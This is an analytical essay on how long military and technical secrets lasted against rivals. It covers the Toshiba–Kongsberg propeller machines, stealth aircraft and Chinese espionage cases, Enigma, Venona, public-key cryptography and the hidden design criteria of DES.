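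Japan and Norway were slow to investigate, and the case became public only in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and chief executive resigned, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Norwegian prosecutors charged only one of the eight people under investigation before a two-year time limit ran out, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). Japan then raised its maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, and Norway announced a new export control law.

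### Did the machines make the submarines quiet?

The Victor III, the first Soviet nuclear submarine whose quietness surprised the American navy, predated the sale, so the sale cannot explain why it was quiet. Some politicians in Washington nevertheless said that the sale alone had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Walker begins spying |
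| 1978 | The first Victor III is in service |
| 1981 | The American navy grasps how quiet the Victor III is |
| December 1983 | Two nine-axis machines are in place in Leningrad |
| Late 1984 | The five-axis machines are all working |
| About 1985 | The first Akula is in service |

The Victor III went to sea five years before the first machines were ready. Its designers had made its machinery quieter. In 1984 the chief of naval operations, Admiral James Watkins, told Congress that long towed microphones, which pick up low frequencies, had found the Victor III every time. Cote infers that the propeller's low tones remained but the generators' higher tones had largely gone. The Soviets had probably adopted rafting, which puts machinery on a platform with flexible mounts so that less vibration reaches the hull. The United States had done this in the early 1960s.

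The case that the Toshiba machines made Soviet submarines quieter is stronger for the Akula. Its steady propeller tones were so faint that its general background noise hid them. Sickle-shaped blades, which curve backward, help reduce these tones because they enter the uneven water gradually. Cote believes that the Toshiba machines enabled the Soviets to make such propellers, and two of the machines were in place early enough to have cut the first Akula's propeller. But they cannot explain the rest of the boat, because its designers must have settled the machinery and hull well before December 1983.

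The Soviets may not have needed the machines even for the propellers. Soviet researchers had published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974. Norwegian experts, and apparently American ones, thought that Soviet workers could have made good propellers by casting them roughly and finishing them by hand. American shipyards still did much of this work by hand. Hand finishing was slow, however, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The head of Norway's defence research establishment therefore thought that the sale had mainly let the Soviets make quiet propellers faster and in greater numbers.

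This was still a serious loss. Soviet industry had to build new factories and develop new materials before it could use many of the Western designs it copied, but one or two of these machines could make propellers for a large part of the fleet without Soviet industry having to learn to copy the machines. A navy can also put a new propeller on an old submarine, whereas most other quieting has to be part of the original design.

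If the propeller had been the main problem, older Soviet submarines should have become much quieter within a few years. In one story, the Americans followed a noisy submarine to port and found it much quieter when it came out again. However, Western military experts mostly credited the improvement to new classes of submarine. Cote reports that even in the 1980s Soviet missile submarines stayed louder than the best attack submarines, partly because the navy had trouble making shipyards pay for strict quality control. The yards belonged to separate and powerful ministries. Better milling machines also did not reduce the noise from badly made pumps.

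Norwegian defence researchers estimated that Soviet submarine noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would fall to a twentieth of its original level in about 13 years, so the whole reduction attributed to the sale could have happened by about 1980 without it. Noise probably fell less steadily than the researchers estimated, since the Americans were still finding new Soviet submarines surprisingly loud in 1976. But the estimate reflects the many small improvements the Soviets were making, as the Americans had done before them.

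The American navy's experts leaned towards this view. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare, called the Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the navy, said that the Soviets had mostly not stolen or bought their submarine advances from the United States, but he made exceptions for acoustics and production technology, a category that includes the milling machines.

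Toshiba argued that it had not been the first to supply such equipment. Its employees had seen propeller machines from the French company Forest Line in the Soviet Union in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. An American official replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". The Victor III had started to get quieter before then, but propellers may have become quieter only after the equipment arrived.

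Both sides had a reason to exaggerate. Toshiba was fighting to keep $2.3 billion of American sales. The Pentagon's export control office was resisting attempts in Congress to relax its rules, and Wicken argues that the office publicised the affair to win support.

### The damage estimates

The sellers received about $30 million. Estimates of the damage to the American navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London.

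The estimates vary widely partly because people were pricing different remedies. *Ripped Off by the Japanese*, by the conservative columnist Schlafly, attributes the $1 billion figure to developing better sensors. Senators heard estimates of $20–30 billion. Some people gave $30 billion as the cost of a new generation of anti-submarine equipment, but MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal* links that figure to a proposal for 30 new nuclear submarines within ten years. It is unclear what the $100 billion would have bought.

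A more basic problem is that all these figures attribute to the sale the full cost of responding to quieter Soviet submarines. The United States would have faced most of that cost anyway. It spent or budgeted $15 billion between 1983 and 1987 on new ways to detect submarines, and it must have committed much of this money before anyone in Washington knew of the sale. In mid-1986, months before the affair became public, the Federation of American Scientists (1986) was already calling Soviet quieting probably the most important development in the naval balance. A fair estimate would count only the cost of having to respond sooner, which depends on how much time the machines saved the Soviet Union.

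### The lead and the time saved

The United States led the Soviet Union in submarine quieting by about 9 to 18 years, depending on the comparison. The United States put machinery on rafts in the *Thresher* in 1961, and the Soviets apparently did so 17 years later, in the Victor III in 1978. The Akula of about 1985 was roughly as quiet as the American Sturgeon class of 1967 and the early Los Angeles class of 1976. The lead had shrunk by then, though the latest American submarines were still quieter than the Akula.

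The time to disclosure is harder to establish. SOSUS first detected a Soviet submarine in January 1962, and Walker started spying in 1967. If he was the first to reveal how well the system worked, the secret lasted at least five years, and longer if he did not reveal it immediately.

Walker may have saved the Soviets several years. If his material led to the doctrine that ended Project 696 in about 1975, and Soviet leaders would otherwise not have been convinced until *Scientific American* described SOSUS to the general public in 1981, he saved them about six years. He saved them much less, perhaps almost no time, if Soviet designers were already on course for a quieter submarine.

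For the milling machines, a reasonable range is zero to four years. The figure would be about zero if Soviet workers could have finished the first Akula propellers by hand, or if the French machines were good enough. It could be as high as four if the Soviets needed machines like Toshiba's and would have had to find another seller. They had taken about four years to get from their first approach in 1979 to a working machine, and might have needed as long again. This range applies to the first few submarines. Finishing propellers by hand for the whole fleet could have taken much longer, but there are no public figures for how many propellers Soviet workers could finish in a year.

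## Stealth aircraft: Soviet theory, American secrecy and Chinese theft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little of a radar's energy that defenders detect it late or not at all. The United States put the first one into service in 1983, and no other country did so until China in 2017. American secrecy explains only part of that lead, because the basic theory was in print and the Soviet Union knew about the programme almost from the start.

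### How stealth works

A radar sends a pulse of radio waves and detects the echo. The pulse spreads as it travels, so the energy that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The returning echo spreads in the same way. The strength of the echo at the radar is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance and σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the aircraft reflects radio waves back to the radar.

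The radar detects the aircraft when the echo rises above some minimum strength. An aircraft with a smaller cross-section can come closer before that happens, but the detection range shrinks only with the fourth root of the cross-section. Halving the cross-section shortens the range by just 16%. To cut the range to a tenth, designers have to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. A radar that could detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 miles would then detect the stealthy one at 20.

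American officials set themselves this tenfold cut in 1974. According to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021), they chose such an ambitious goal because Soviet-made air defences had done so much damage over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war that American aircraft seemed to have little chance of reaching targets in the Soviet Union. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, therefore started a joint programme. The designers could not shrink an aircraft to a ten-thousandth of its normal size, so they had to get rid of its radar reflections instead.

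Special coatings absorb some radar waves, but the shape of the aircraft matters more. If designers tilt every surface so that it reflects the waves away from the radar, little comes back. Lockheed did this with flat panels on the F-117, a small attack aircraft, and Northrop did it with smooth curves on the B-2, a long-range bomber.

### A Soviet theory in American hands

To design such a shape, engineers had to predict how it would scatter radar waves. The existing theory worked well for large smooth surfaces but badly for edges. This hardly mattered for an ordinary aircraft, whose surfaces reflect far more radar than its edges do, but on a stealth aircraft the edges produce much of the remaining echo.

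Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to calculate the missing part and published it in 1962. A US Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical literature brought his work to the American designers. Northrop's team in particular recognised it as a major breakthrough. Ufimtsev had also been reading unclassified American research on scattering.

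The Soviet Union thus gave away an important part of stealth technology. Soviet censors presumably saw no military use for the theory in 1962, and it had none at the time, because calculating how a whole aircraft would scatter radar waves required computers that did not yet exist. Stealthy shapes also tended to be unstable in flight, so they needed a computer to correct the controls faster than a pilot could.

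The United States had funded radar research since the 1950s, at universities such as Michigan and Ohio State and at outdoor ranges that could measure very faint echoes. Northrop had set up a radar physics group in the early 1960s. When Ufimtsev's theory arrived, the Americans had people who could understand it and equipment to test it. The theory was valuable to them because they already knew the field, just as the stolen British papers on the atomic bomb had been valuable to Soviet physicists.

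### Secrecy that began after the leak

The stealth programme began at the lowest level of secrecy, Confidential. By 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, the Soviets had learned about it by reading American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. In 1976 the Pentagon made the programme a Special Access Program, its highest level of secrecy. The Soviets already knew that the United States was trying to build a stealth aircraft, so the Pentagon could hide only how it was doing so and how well the aircraft worked.

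Harold Brown, the defence secretary, admitted in 1980 that the stealth programme existed. But the F-117 itself stayed secret until November 1988, seven years after its first flight and five years after it entered service. Even Britain, America's closest ally, heard about it only in late 1985.

Leaks continued, and some may have helped the United States. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-root rule, a Soviet analyst relying on these figures would have calculated detection ranges that differed by a factor of nearly 50. According to Westwick, the CIA did not entirely mind this confusion. Some officials also wanted the Soviets to know that stealth existed, because a weapon can deter only rivals who know about it.

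Secrecy added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2. New employees were paid for weeks or months while they waited for a clearance and could not work on the project. The figure doesn't include effects that are harder to measure, such as the limits classification put on communication between the B-2's designers and the workers who had to build it. They needed to communicate because the coatings behaved differently at different temperatures and humidity levels, and because designers had to know when they had drawn something that nobody could make.

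However, secrecy may have sped up the smaller projects. Lockheed flew its first stealth prototype 20 months after getting the contract, and the F-117 took 31 months. Westwick credits secrecy with keeping away auditors and members of Congress. That is plausible, but a small, experienced team building a small aircraft might have been quick anyway.

The B-2's flying-wing design, which has no separate fuselage, came from a breach of compartmentalisation. DARPA and the Air Force kept Lockheed and Northrop strictly apart. But when Lockheed proposed a flying wing for a surveillance aircraft project that Northrop went on to win, DARPA managers liked the idea enough to hint at it to Northrop. Northrop did not use the idea for that aircraft, but later used it for the B-2.

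### Why the Soviet Union did not follow

The Soviets had Ufimtsev, and they had known about the American programme since 1975. Soviet military theorists worked out how stealth and precision weapons together would change warfare, in some respects before the Americans did. Yet the Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft. Russia's first, the Su-57, entered service in about 2020, some 37 years after the F-117. A 2025 opinion article in Asia Times, *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, put deliveries at just over 20 after three decades of work.

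Westwick argues that stealth depended on manufacturing as much as design. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Lockheed division that built the F-117, said the Soviets could not copy an earlier Lockheed aircraft even with the blueprints because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium. Soviet shipyards were in fact building whole submarine hulls out of titanium, but his point may apply to the coatings and very fine tolerances that stealth required. The Soviet lag in computers would also have made design and flight control harder.

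The difficulty of building a stealth aircraft does not explain all of the 37 years. Stealth is most useful to a country that plans to fly through enemy air defences, and the Soviet Union relied more heavily on missiles and its own air defences. It then collapsed in 1991, eight years after the F-117 entered service, and Russia was short of money for the next decade. Nobody knows how soon a solvent Soviet Union would have had a stealth aircraft if it had made one a priority.

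More of the secret came out after the Cold War. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), an article in The Diplomat by Andrea and Mauro Gilli replying to a critic, lists the ways a rival could learn about stealth. American engineering professors had been publishing on it since the 1980s. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, and Russia and China examined the wreck extensively. The wreck gave them samples of the structure and coatings, though from an aircraft designed in the 1970s. From the 2000s, China was also stealing data on newer aircraft.

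### What American courts established

The best-documented thief was Su Bin, who ran an aviation company in China with an office in Canada. He admitted conspiring with two people in China, from October 2008 to March 2014, to break into the computers of American defence contractors, including Boeing. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*, the two were Chinese military officers, and the group addressed its reports on the stolen material to the intelligence department of the Chinese general staff.

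Su chose what to steal. One of the officers would break into a network and send him a list of its files. In January 2010 Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government’s Response to Defendant Su Bin’s Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). He also translated some of the stolen documents and showed others to experts in China. The Soviet Union had needed a large bureaucracy to match what its engineers wanted with what its spies could get, whereas Su could do much of this by marking up a list.

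Most of the data known to have been stolen concerned the C-17, a military transport aircraft that is not stealthy. The number of files taken is uncertain. Prosecutors cited one officer's claim that the group had taken 85,000 C-17 files. The Register (2014) reported that the hackers claimed 630,000 files, totalling 65 gigabytes, and The Washington Times (2016) attributed the same numbers to court documents. All these figures seem to come from the thieves, who had reason to impress their superiors. But one of the file lists in Su's e-mails closely matched the files on Boeing's own computers, which shows that the theft was real. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that the C-17 data included classified information.

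The sentencing papers describe two documents about stealth fighters in detail:

- In April 2010 one of the officers sent Su photographs of slides about the launcher that pushes missiles out of the F-22. The F-22 carries its missiles inside its body because missiles under the wings would reflect radar. The engineer who had prepared the slides, for a training session in March 2004, said that a reader could reverse-engineer much of the work on the launcher from the drawings and descriptions. The full presentation ran to over 140 pages, but the FBI showed him only five images.
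- In May 2012 Su e-mailed a partly translated flight test plan for the F-35. Engineers had spent 59,959 hours on the original, which they finished in August 2001. It set out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many hours to fly them, and which instruments and techniques to use.

The launcher slides therefore stayed secret for at most about six years and the test plan for just under eleven. Neither document explains how to make a stealthy surface. The test plan would mainly have helped Chinese managers organise a test programme, a task in which a country building its first stealth fighter lacks experience.

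Su also wrote reports about an American military system that the court papers call only Project A. He described the material as more highly classified than any the group had seen before, and said it would help China develop its own version faster. Su hoped to make money from the stolen data, so he may have exaggerated its value. He had similarly said that the other thefts would let China catch up rapidly with American levels.

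Su pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, covering both the break-ins and the illegal export of military data, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue separate charges of stealing trade secrets. They asked for 57 months in prison, his lawyers asked for 30, and the judge gave him 46. The two sides also disagreed about the value of seven of the C-17 manuals. An Air Force colonel estimated that they had cost Boeing $1.5–1.9 million to write, while an expert for the defence, who had not seen them, estimated about $740,000. The cost of writing the manuals is a poor guide to how much they helped China.

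Noshir Gowadia worked at Northrop until 1986 and helped design the B-2's propulsion system, including ways to hide its exhaust from heat-seeking missiles. Between 2003 and 2005 he travelled to China several times and designed a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a Chinese cruise missile, for which he received at least $110,000. A jury in Hawaii convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison. Unlike a stolen file, he could adapt American knowledge to a Chinese weapon and correct mistakes as they came up. But his Northrop experience was nearly twenty years old when he worked on the missile, and it was in exhausts rather than the shape of a whole aircraft.

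The third case involved jet engines. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited employees of Western aviation companies to give talks at Chinese universities and paid their expenses. While his guests were at dinner, his colleagues hacked the computers in their hotel rooms or copied the data on them. In 2017 he approached an employee of GE Aviation, whose composite fan module no other company had been able to duplicate.

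Xu did not get the fan module. The FBI took over the employee's side of the correspondence, and GE agreed to let it send Xu a two-page document as bait. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he arrived to meet the employee. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021 of conspiracy and attempt, and he received 20 years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Evidence at the trial also showed that in 2013 he had directed an insider at a French engine maker's plant in China to put malware on a colleague's computer. The fan was for large commercial engines and would not have fitted a fighter, but the case shows that Chinese intelligence was still putting considerable effort into getting foreign engine technology.

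### What the press reported

The most important alleged theft never came before a court. According to The National Interest's *Get Angry*, Lockheed Martin found in 2007 that Chinese hackers had been stealing technical documents about the F-35, and other hackers later broke into an Australian subcontractor. The article infers that China probably used this material in the J-20, its first stealth fighter, because a sensor on the J-20 looks very like one on the F-35. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, as saying that the Chinese had put their thefts to good use. Honrada's *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China’s rival J-35* (2026) makes a similar claim about the J-35, a newer Chinese fighter.

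The break-ins probably happened, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of theft than it looks. Designers who want a small radar echo all work with the same physics, so their aircraft tend to look alike, and photographs of American stealth aircraft have been public for decades. A Chinese engineer could have copied the outside of the sensor from a picture. It is impossible to tell from public sources whether the inside is also a copy.

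The F-22 slides and F-35 test plan that Su obtained came too late to have determined the J-20's basic shape, although they could have helped with testing and with the changes that the Chengdu aircraft company made to later prototypes. Work on the J-20 began around 2006 or 2007, and the Chinese air force chose Chengdu's proposal in 2008. Su's conspiracy began only in October of that year. The prototype first flew in January 2011, nine months after the F-22 slides reached Su and 16 months before he sent on the F-35 test plan.

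The timing of the 2007 F-35 thefts would fit much better, since Chinese designers were then still choosing a layout. But they already had some earlier research to build on. The Diplomat's *What a 19-Year-Old Study Tells Us About China's J-20* (2022) describes a 2003 Chinese study of advanced fighters, which came before both the break-ins at Lockheed and Su's conspiracy. China's system has not had a defector like the Soviet Union's Vetrov, so there are no published scores in which Chinese engineers say how much time they saved.

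### How far behind the Chinese fighters were

*China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021) compares the J-20 with the J-10, an earlier Chinese fighter. The last row of the table adds the J-35, a smaller stealth fighter that resembles the F-35.

| American fighter | In service | Chinese fighter | In service | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 1979 | J-10 | 2006 | 27 |
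| F-22 | 2005 | J-20 | 2017 | 12 |
| F-35 | 2015 | J-35 | About 2025 | About 10 |

The lag has shrunk by more than half, mostly between the J-10 and the J-20. The J-20 also arrived sooner than American officials had expected. In 2009 Robert Gates, by then defence secretary, said that China would have no fighters of this generation by 2020. He was arguing for an end to F-22 production at the time, and a slow Chinese programme made that easier to defend. *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science* (Cheung, 2011), written after the aircraft had appeared, was more accurate. It forecast that the J-20 would enter service in another five to ten years, and the aircraft did so in six.

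China's lag behind the F-22 depends on what counts as a comparable aircraft. The J-20 of 2017 flew with Russian engines because China had not finished the intended engine, the WS-15. Janes, a defence publisher, shows one still using Russian engines at an air show in August 2022. The WS-15 should let the J-20 fly well above the speed of sound without afterburners, which burn fuel very fast. The F-22 could do this from the start. In 2026 Army Recognition's *China’s J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* reported a photograph of a J-20A, the upgraded version, that seemed to have come off the production line with the new engine. If a comparable aircraft must have such an engine, China was about 21 years behind, instead of 12.

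### Has complexity defeated imitation?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* that weapons have become too complex for imitation to save a rival time or money. They support this by comparing China's stealth fighters with the German navy before the First World War. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, which carried far more heavy guns than its predecessors, entered service in December 1906 and made every older battleship look obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later, in October 1909.

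The Gillis told Gady in an interview that they chose China because it should have favoured the view that theft and globalisation make copying easy. China had far more foreign investment and trade than Imperial Germany, and it could steal files over the internet. If that view were right, China should have caught up faster than Germany did. It took four times as long, and the Gillis doubted that it had really caught up even then.

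They think a copier faces two obstacles. First, the necessary skill is spread among thousands of people, so kidnapping one brilliant engineer would no longer be much use. Second, parts affect one another. A perfectly made component may corrode because of the metal in the part next to it, and an American component may cause unexpected trouble in an aircraft full of Chinese ones. A copier therefore has to understand the whole system, and by the time it does, it could have designed its own aircraft.

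Political scientists objected that a determined government would find a way. Mauro Gilli replied with the example of jet engines. China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the decade before 2019, yet its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why.

A serious weakness of the comparison with Germany is that the two countries started from very different positions. In 1906 Germany was one of the world's leading industrial powers, with excellent steelworks and gunmakers and a large shipbuilding industry. China had not yet put a modern fighter of its own design into service when it began to think about stealth fighters. It would probably have taken longer than Germany even if fighters had been no more complicated than battleships. Two cases are too few to separate the effect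 of complexity from the effect of a late start.

Within China, however, the more complex aircraft had the shorter delay. The J-20 arrived 12 years after its American counterpart, while the simpler J-10 arrived 27 years after its own. The Gillis could fairly answer that China had spent the years in between building the industry that they say a copier needs. They claimed only that catching up would take time and effort, not that it was impossible. But if that industry explains the shorter delay, complexity gives the leader much less protection against a rival whose industry is already large and advanced, as China's now is.

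Their argument has held up best for engines. China took roughly forty years to get from its first work on modern fighter engines to the WS-15, despite heavy spending and at least some espionage. Engineers learn to build engines that withstand the heat and stress by finding out why earlier ones broke, and spies cannot easily steal that experience.

This argument is less convincing for stealth itself, because an imperfect stealthy shape can still be useful. Suppose the original design cuts the detection range to a tenth of normal, and a poor copy has ten times the original's radar cross-section. By the fourth-root rule, a radar would detect the copy at about 18% of the normal range instead of 10%. That difference might decide a fight between the two aircraft, but the copy would still be a very difficult target for most air defences. This may be why China could field a stealth fighter nearly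 a decade before it had the engine for it.

The quality of the J-20's stealth is not publicly known. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* reports that in 2022 General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the US Air Force's commander in the Pacific, said the aircraft was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over". He may have had good intelligence, but he was speaking about the older version, and commanders seldom say in public that they fear a rival's aircraft.

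China has learned to make the J-20 in quantity, whereas the Soviet Union often failed to mass-produce advanced electronics. Balestrieri (2026), in *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*, reports that open-source trackers put the fleet at about 500, compared with the 187 F-22s that the United States built. This comparison overstates China's relative strength, because the United States chose to stop at 187, and it and its allies have well over a thousand F-35s. But 500 aircraft in nine years is an average of about 55 a year, and production is apparently speeding up. Ahlawat (2026) cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, that China could have as many as 1,000 by 2030, which would require building about 125 a year.

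The newer models also suggest that China is not stuck. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the J-20A flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai air show four years after observers first saw a prototype in December 2022. The J-35 has taken off from the aircraft carrier *Fujian* by electromagnetic catapult, making China the second country, after the United States, to develop a stealth fighter that can fly from a carrier. However, Balestrieri rates American pilots as better, and China has not fought a war since 1979, so the gap between the two air forces may be larger than the gap between their aircraft.

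The order in which new aircraft appear in public is poor evidence of who built them first. The F-117 had been in service for five years before the Pentagon published a picture of it. In December 2024 two previously unknown Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying over Chinese cities. Both were tailless, a design that reflects less radar but is harder to control, and no fighter in service anywhere had one like it. The Royal Australian Air Force has since told its personnel that China "now leads innovation rather than following". This may be right, but it relies on what each country has chosen to show. The US Air Force said in March 2025 that experimental aircraft for its next fighter had been flying in secret for about five years.

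## Code-breaking and cryptography: secrets that were ideas

A country that understood the theory of stealth still needed coatings, computers and precise factories to build an aircraft, whereas a good mathematician who learns how to build or break a cipher can often use the idea within weeks. Some of these ideas fit on a page. An advantage in code-breaking, unlike one in bombs or aircraft, also rarely lasts long after the secret gets out, because a state that learns someone is reading its messages can change its ciphers.

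### Enigma

During the Second World War the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that looked like a typewriter. Pressing a key sent a current through several wired wheels, which turned as the operator typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. The army's version had about 159 million million million possible settings, and operators switched to a new one daily.

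Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the Enigma machine in December 1932 and explained their methods to the British and French in July 1939. The British code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park read its first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940. Analysts there guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the heading of a weather report. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so they could rule out any position where a letter of the guess lined up with the same letter in the encrypted text. Machines then searched for settings that would turn the guess into that text.

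About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park by early 1945. Reading Enigma took a large organization, but Germany could have prevented it without one. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read their messages for about ten months. If German commanders had known that the British were reading Enigma, they could have made such changes everywhere. They suspected it several times, but their experts concluded that Enigma was safe, and the commanders blamed spies or radar.

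The British public found out only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a retired air force officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Books in Polish and French had told parts of the story a few years earlier. Thousands of people had kept quiet for almost thirty years after the war.

Moscow had known since the war that Britain was reading German ciphers. John Cairncross, one of the two men historians name as the source of the stolen British report on the atomic bomb, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled decrypted messages to his Soviet contact in London. They included German air force messages from before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. Their effect on the battle is hard to judge, because Soviet commanders had other sources and the British government was also sending them intelligence from Enigma, with its origin disguised.

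The secret therefore lasted about two and a half years against the Soviet Union, counting from January 1940, while the public waited 34 years. The Soviet figure is an upper limit, because two other British spies for Moscow, Anthony Blunt and Kim Philby, also handled decrypts in their intelligence jobs. From 1945 to 1974, secrecy may still have been useful against other governments that used similar machines, but it concealed little from Britain's main rival.

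### Venona

Venona was an American effort to read Soviet diplomatic and intelligence telegrams from the 1940s. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook and then added random numbers from a printed pad. Nobody can break this system if the clerks use each page only once. But in early 1942 the Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages and bound the copies into different pads.

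Suppose two messages, m₁ and m₂, use the same page of random numbers, k. An analyst who subtracts one encrypted message from the other gets

(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂.

The random numbers cancel out, leaving the difference between two coded texts. An analyst can slowly separate the two by guessing at their contents.

The work began in 1943. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the project's leading linguist, read part of a telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. He later recalled that William Weisband, a colleague who spoke Russian, had looked over his shoulder as he did it. Weisband was a Soviet agent, and he had told Moscow about the project by 1948. Philby, by then Britain's intelligence representative in Washington, began to see the results in 1949. Soviet intelligence therefore learned of the breakthrough within about two years, well before the CIA joined the work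 in 1952.

The betrayal did less harm to Venona than a similar one would have done to Bletchley Park. The telegrams were already in American files, and no change of cipher could protect them, so Moscow could only warn its agents. For example, Philby learned that the telegrams implicated Donald Maclean, who fled in May 1951. Analysts exposed Fuchs and other atomic spies and kept working on the telegrams until 1980. The US government published them in 1995.

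Weisband probably did more damage to American efforts to read current Soviet messages. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed its ciphers, and American codebreakers lost the ability to read almost all of them less than two years before the Korean War. The government never charged him with espionage, apparently because a trial would have revealed too much. He served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury.

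Venona's staff was tiny compared with Bletchley Park's, but Moscow learned of both within a few years. Venona's small size gave it little protection because one of the few people with access was a spy.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and someone had to deliver it. Armies and foreign ministries needed huge numbers of keys. James Ellis was a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking and communications security agency. He wondered whether the delivery was necessary.

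According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis built on a suggestion by an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories that the receiver of a telephone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it. Because the receiver helped to hide the message, the caller needed no key. Ellis worked out in bed one night that written messages could in principle work this way too, and the proof took him only a few minutes. In 1970 he described a system that used look-up tables, but the tables were far too big for anyone to build.

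Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found a practical method in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. Suppose the receiver multiplies 5 by 7 and publishes the result, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. The receiver uses the two primes to calculate the power that reverses the process, which is 11. Raising 18 to the 11th power and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2. Primes this small would give no security, because anyone can factor 35, but in 1973 nobody could factor the product of two 100-digit primes.

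In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. Each raises the same public number to a private power, divides the result by a public prime, and sends the remainder. Each then repeats the calculation on the number received, using the same private power as before. Both get the same remainder, which is their key.

There is no public count of how many people at GCHQ knew of the idea. They included the three inventors and the cryptographers who checked it. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that these cryptographers worried at first about making part of the system public. The agency made no move to publicise the idea.

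Outsiders caught up within a few years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and Williamson's method of agreeing on a key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had already reached the basic idea in 1974, about four years after Ellis, with a cruder scheme.

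GCHQ disclosed in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, that it had invented public-key cryptography first. It had an obvious interest in the claim, but it has since published some of the original papers, including two by Ellis from 1970, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics website. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted that this was a case of parallel invention. The US Department of Defense's profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also credits the three British inventors.

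GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its head start. In December 1977, after the Americans had published, Ellis wrote that the idea was being considered for possible applications and that many colleagues feared impostors could exploit it. GCHQ therefore had no clear lead in working technology. It is also uncertain whether the secret stayed inside the agency, because Geoffrey Prime, a GCHQ linguist, spied for the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1977, though no public evidence suggests that he knew about the discovery.

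### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. The American government adopted IBM's cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It published every detail of how DES worked, but not the reasons for the design. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had advised IBM, and many people suspected that the NSA and IBM had hidden a weakness in DES.

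The designers of DES had hidden a method of attack that the cipher could resist. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew of the method by 1974 and built in defences against it. After talks with the NSA, the team kept quiet, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

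The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, starts with two messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES combines each message with the secret key by an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), which flips some of the bits. It flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The unknown key cancels out, much as the random numbers did in the Soviet telegrams.

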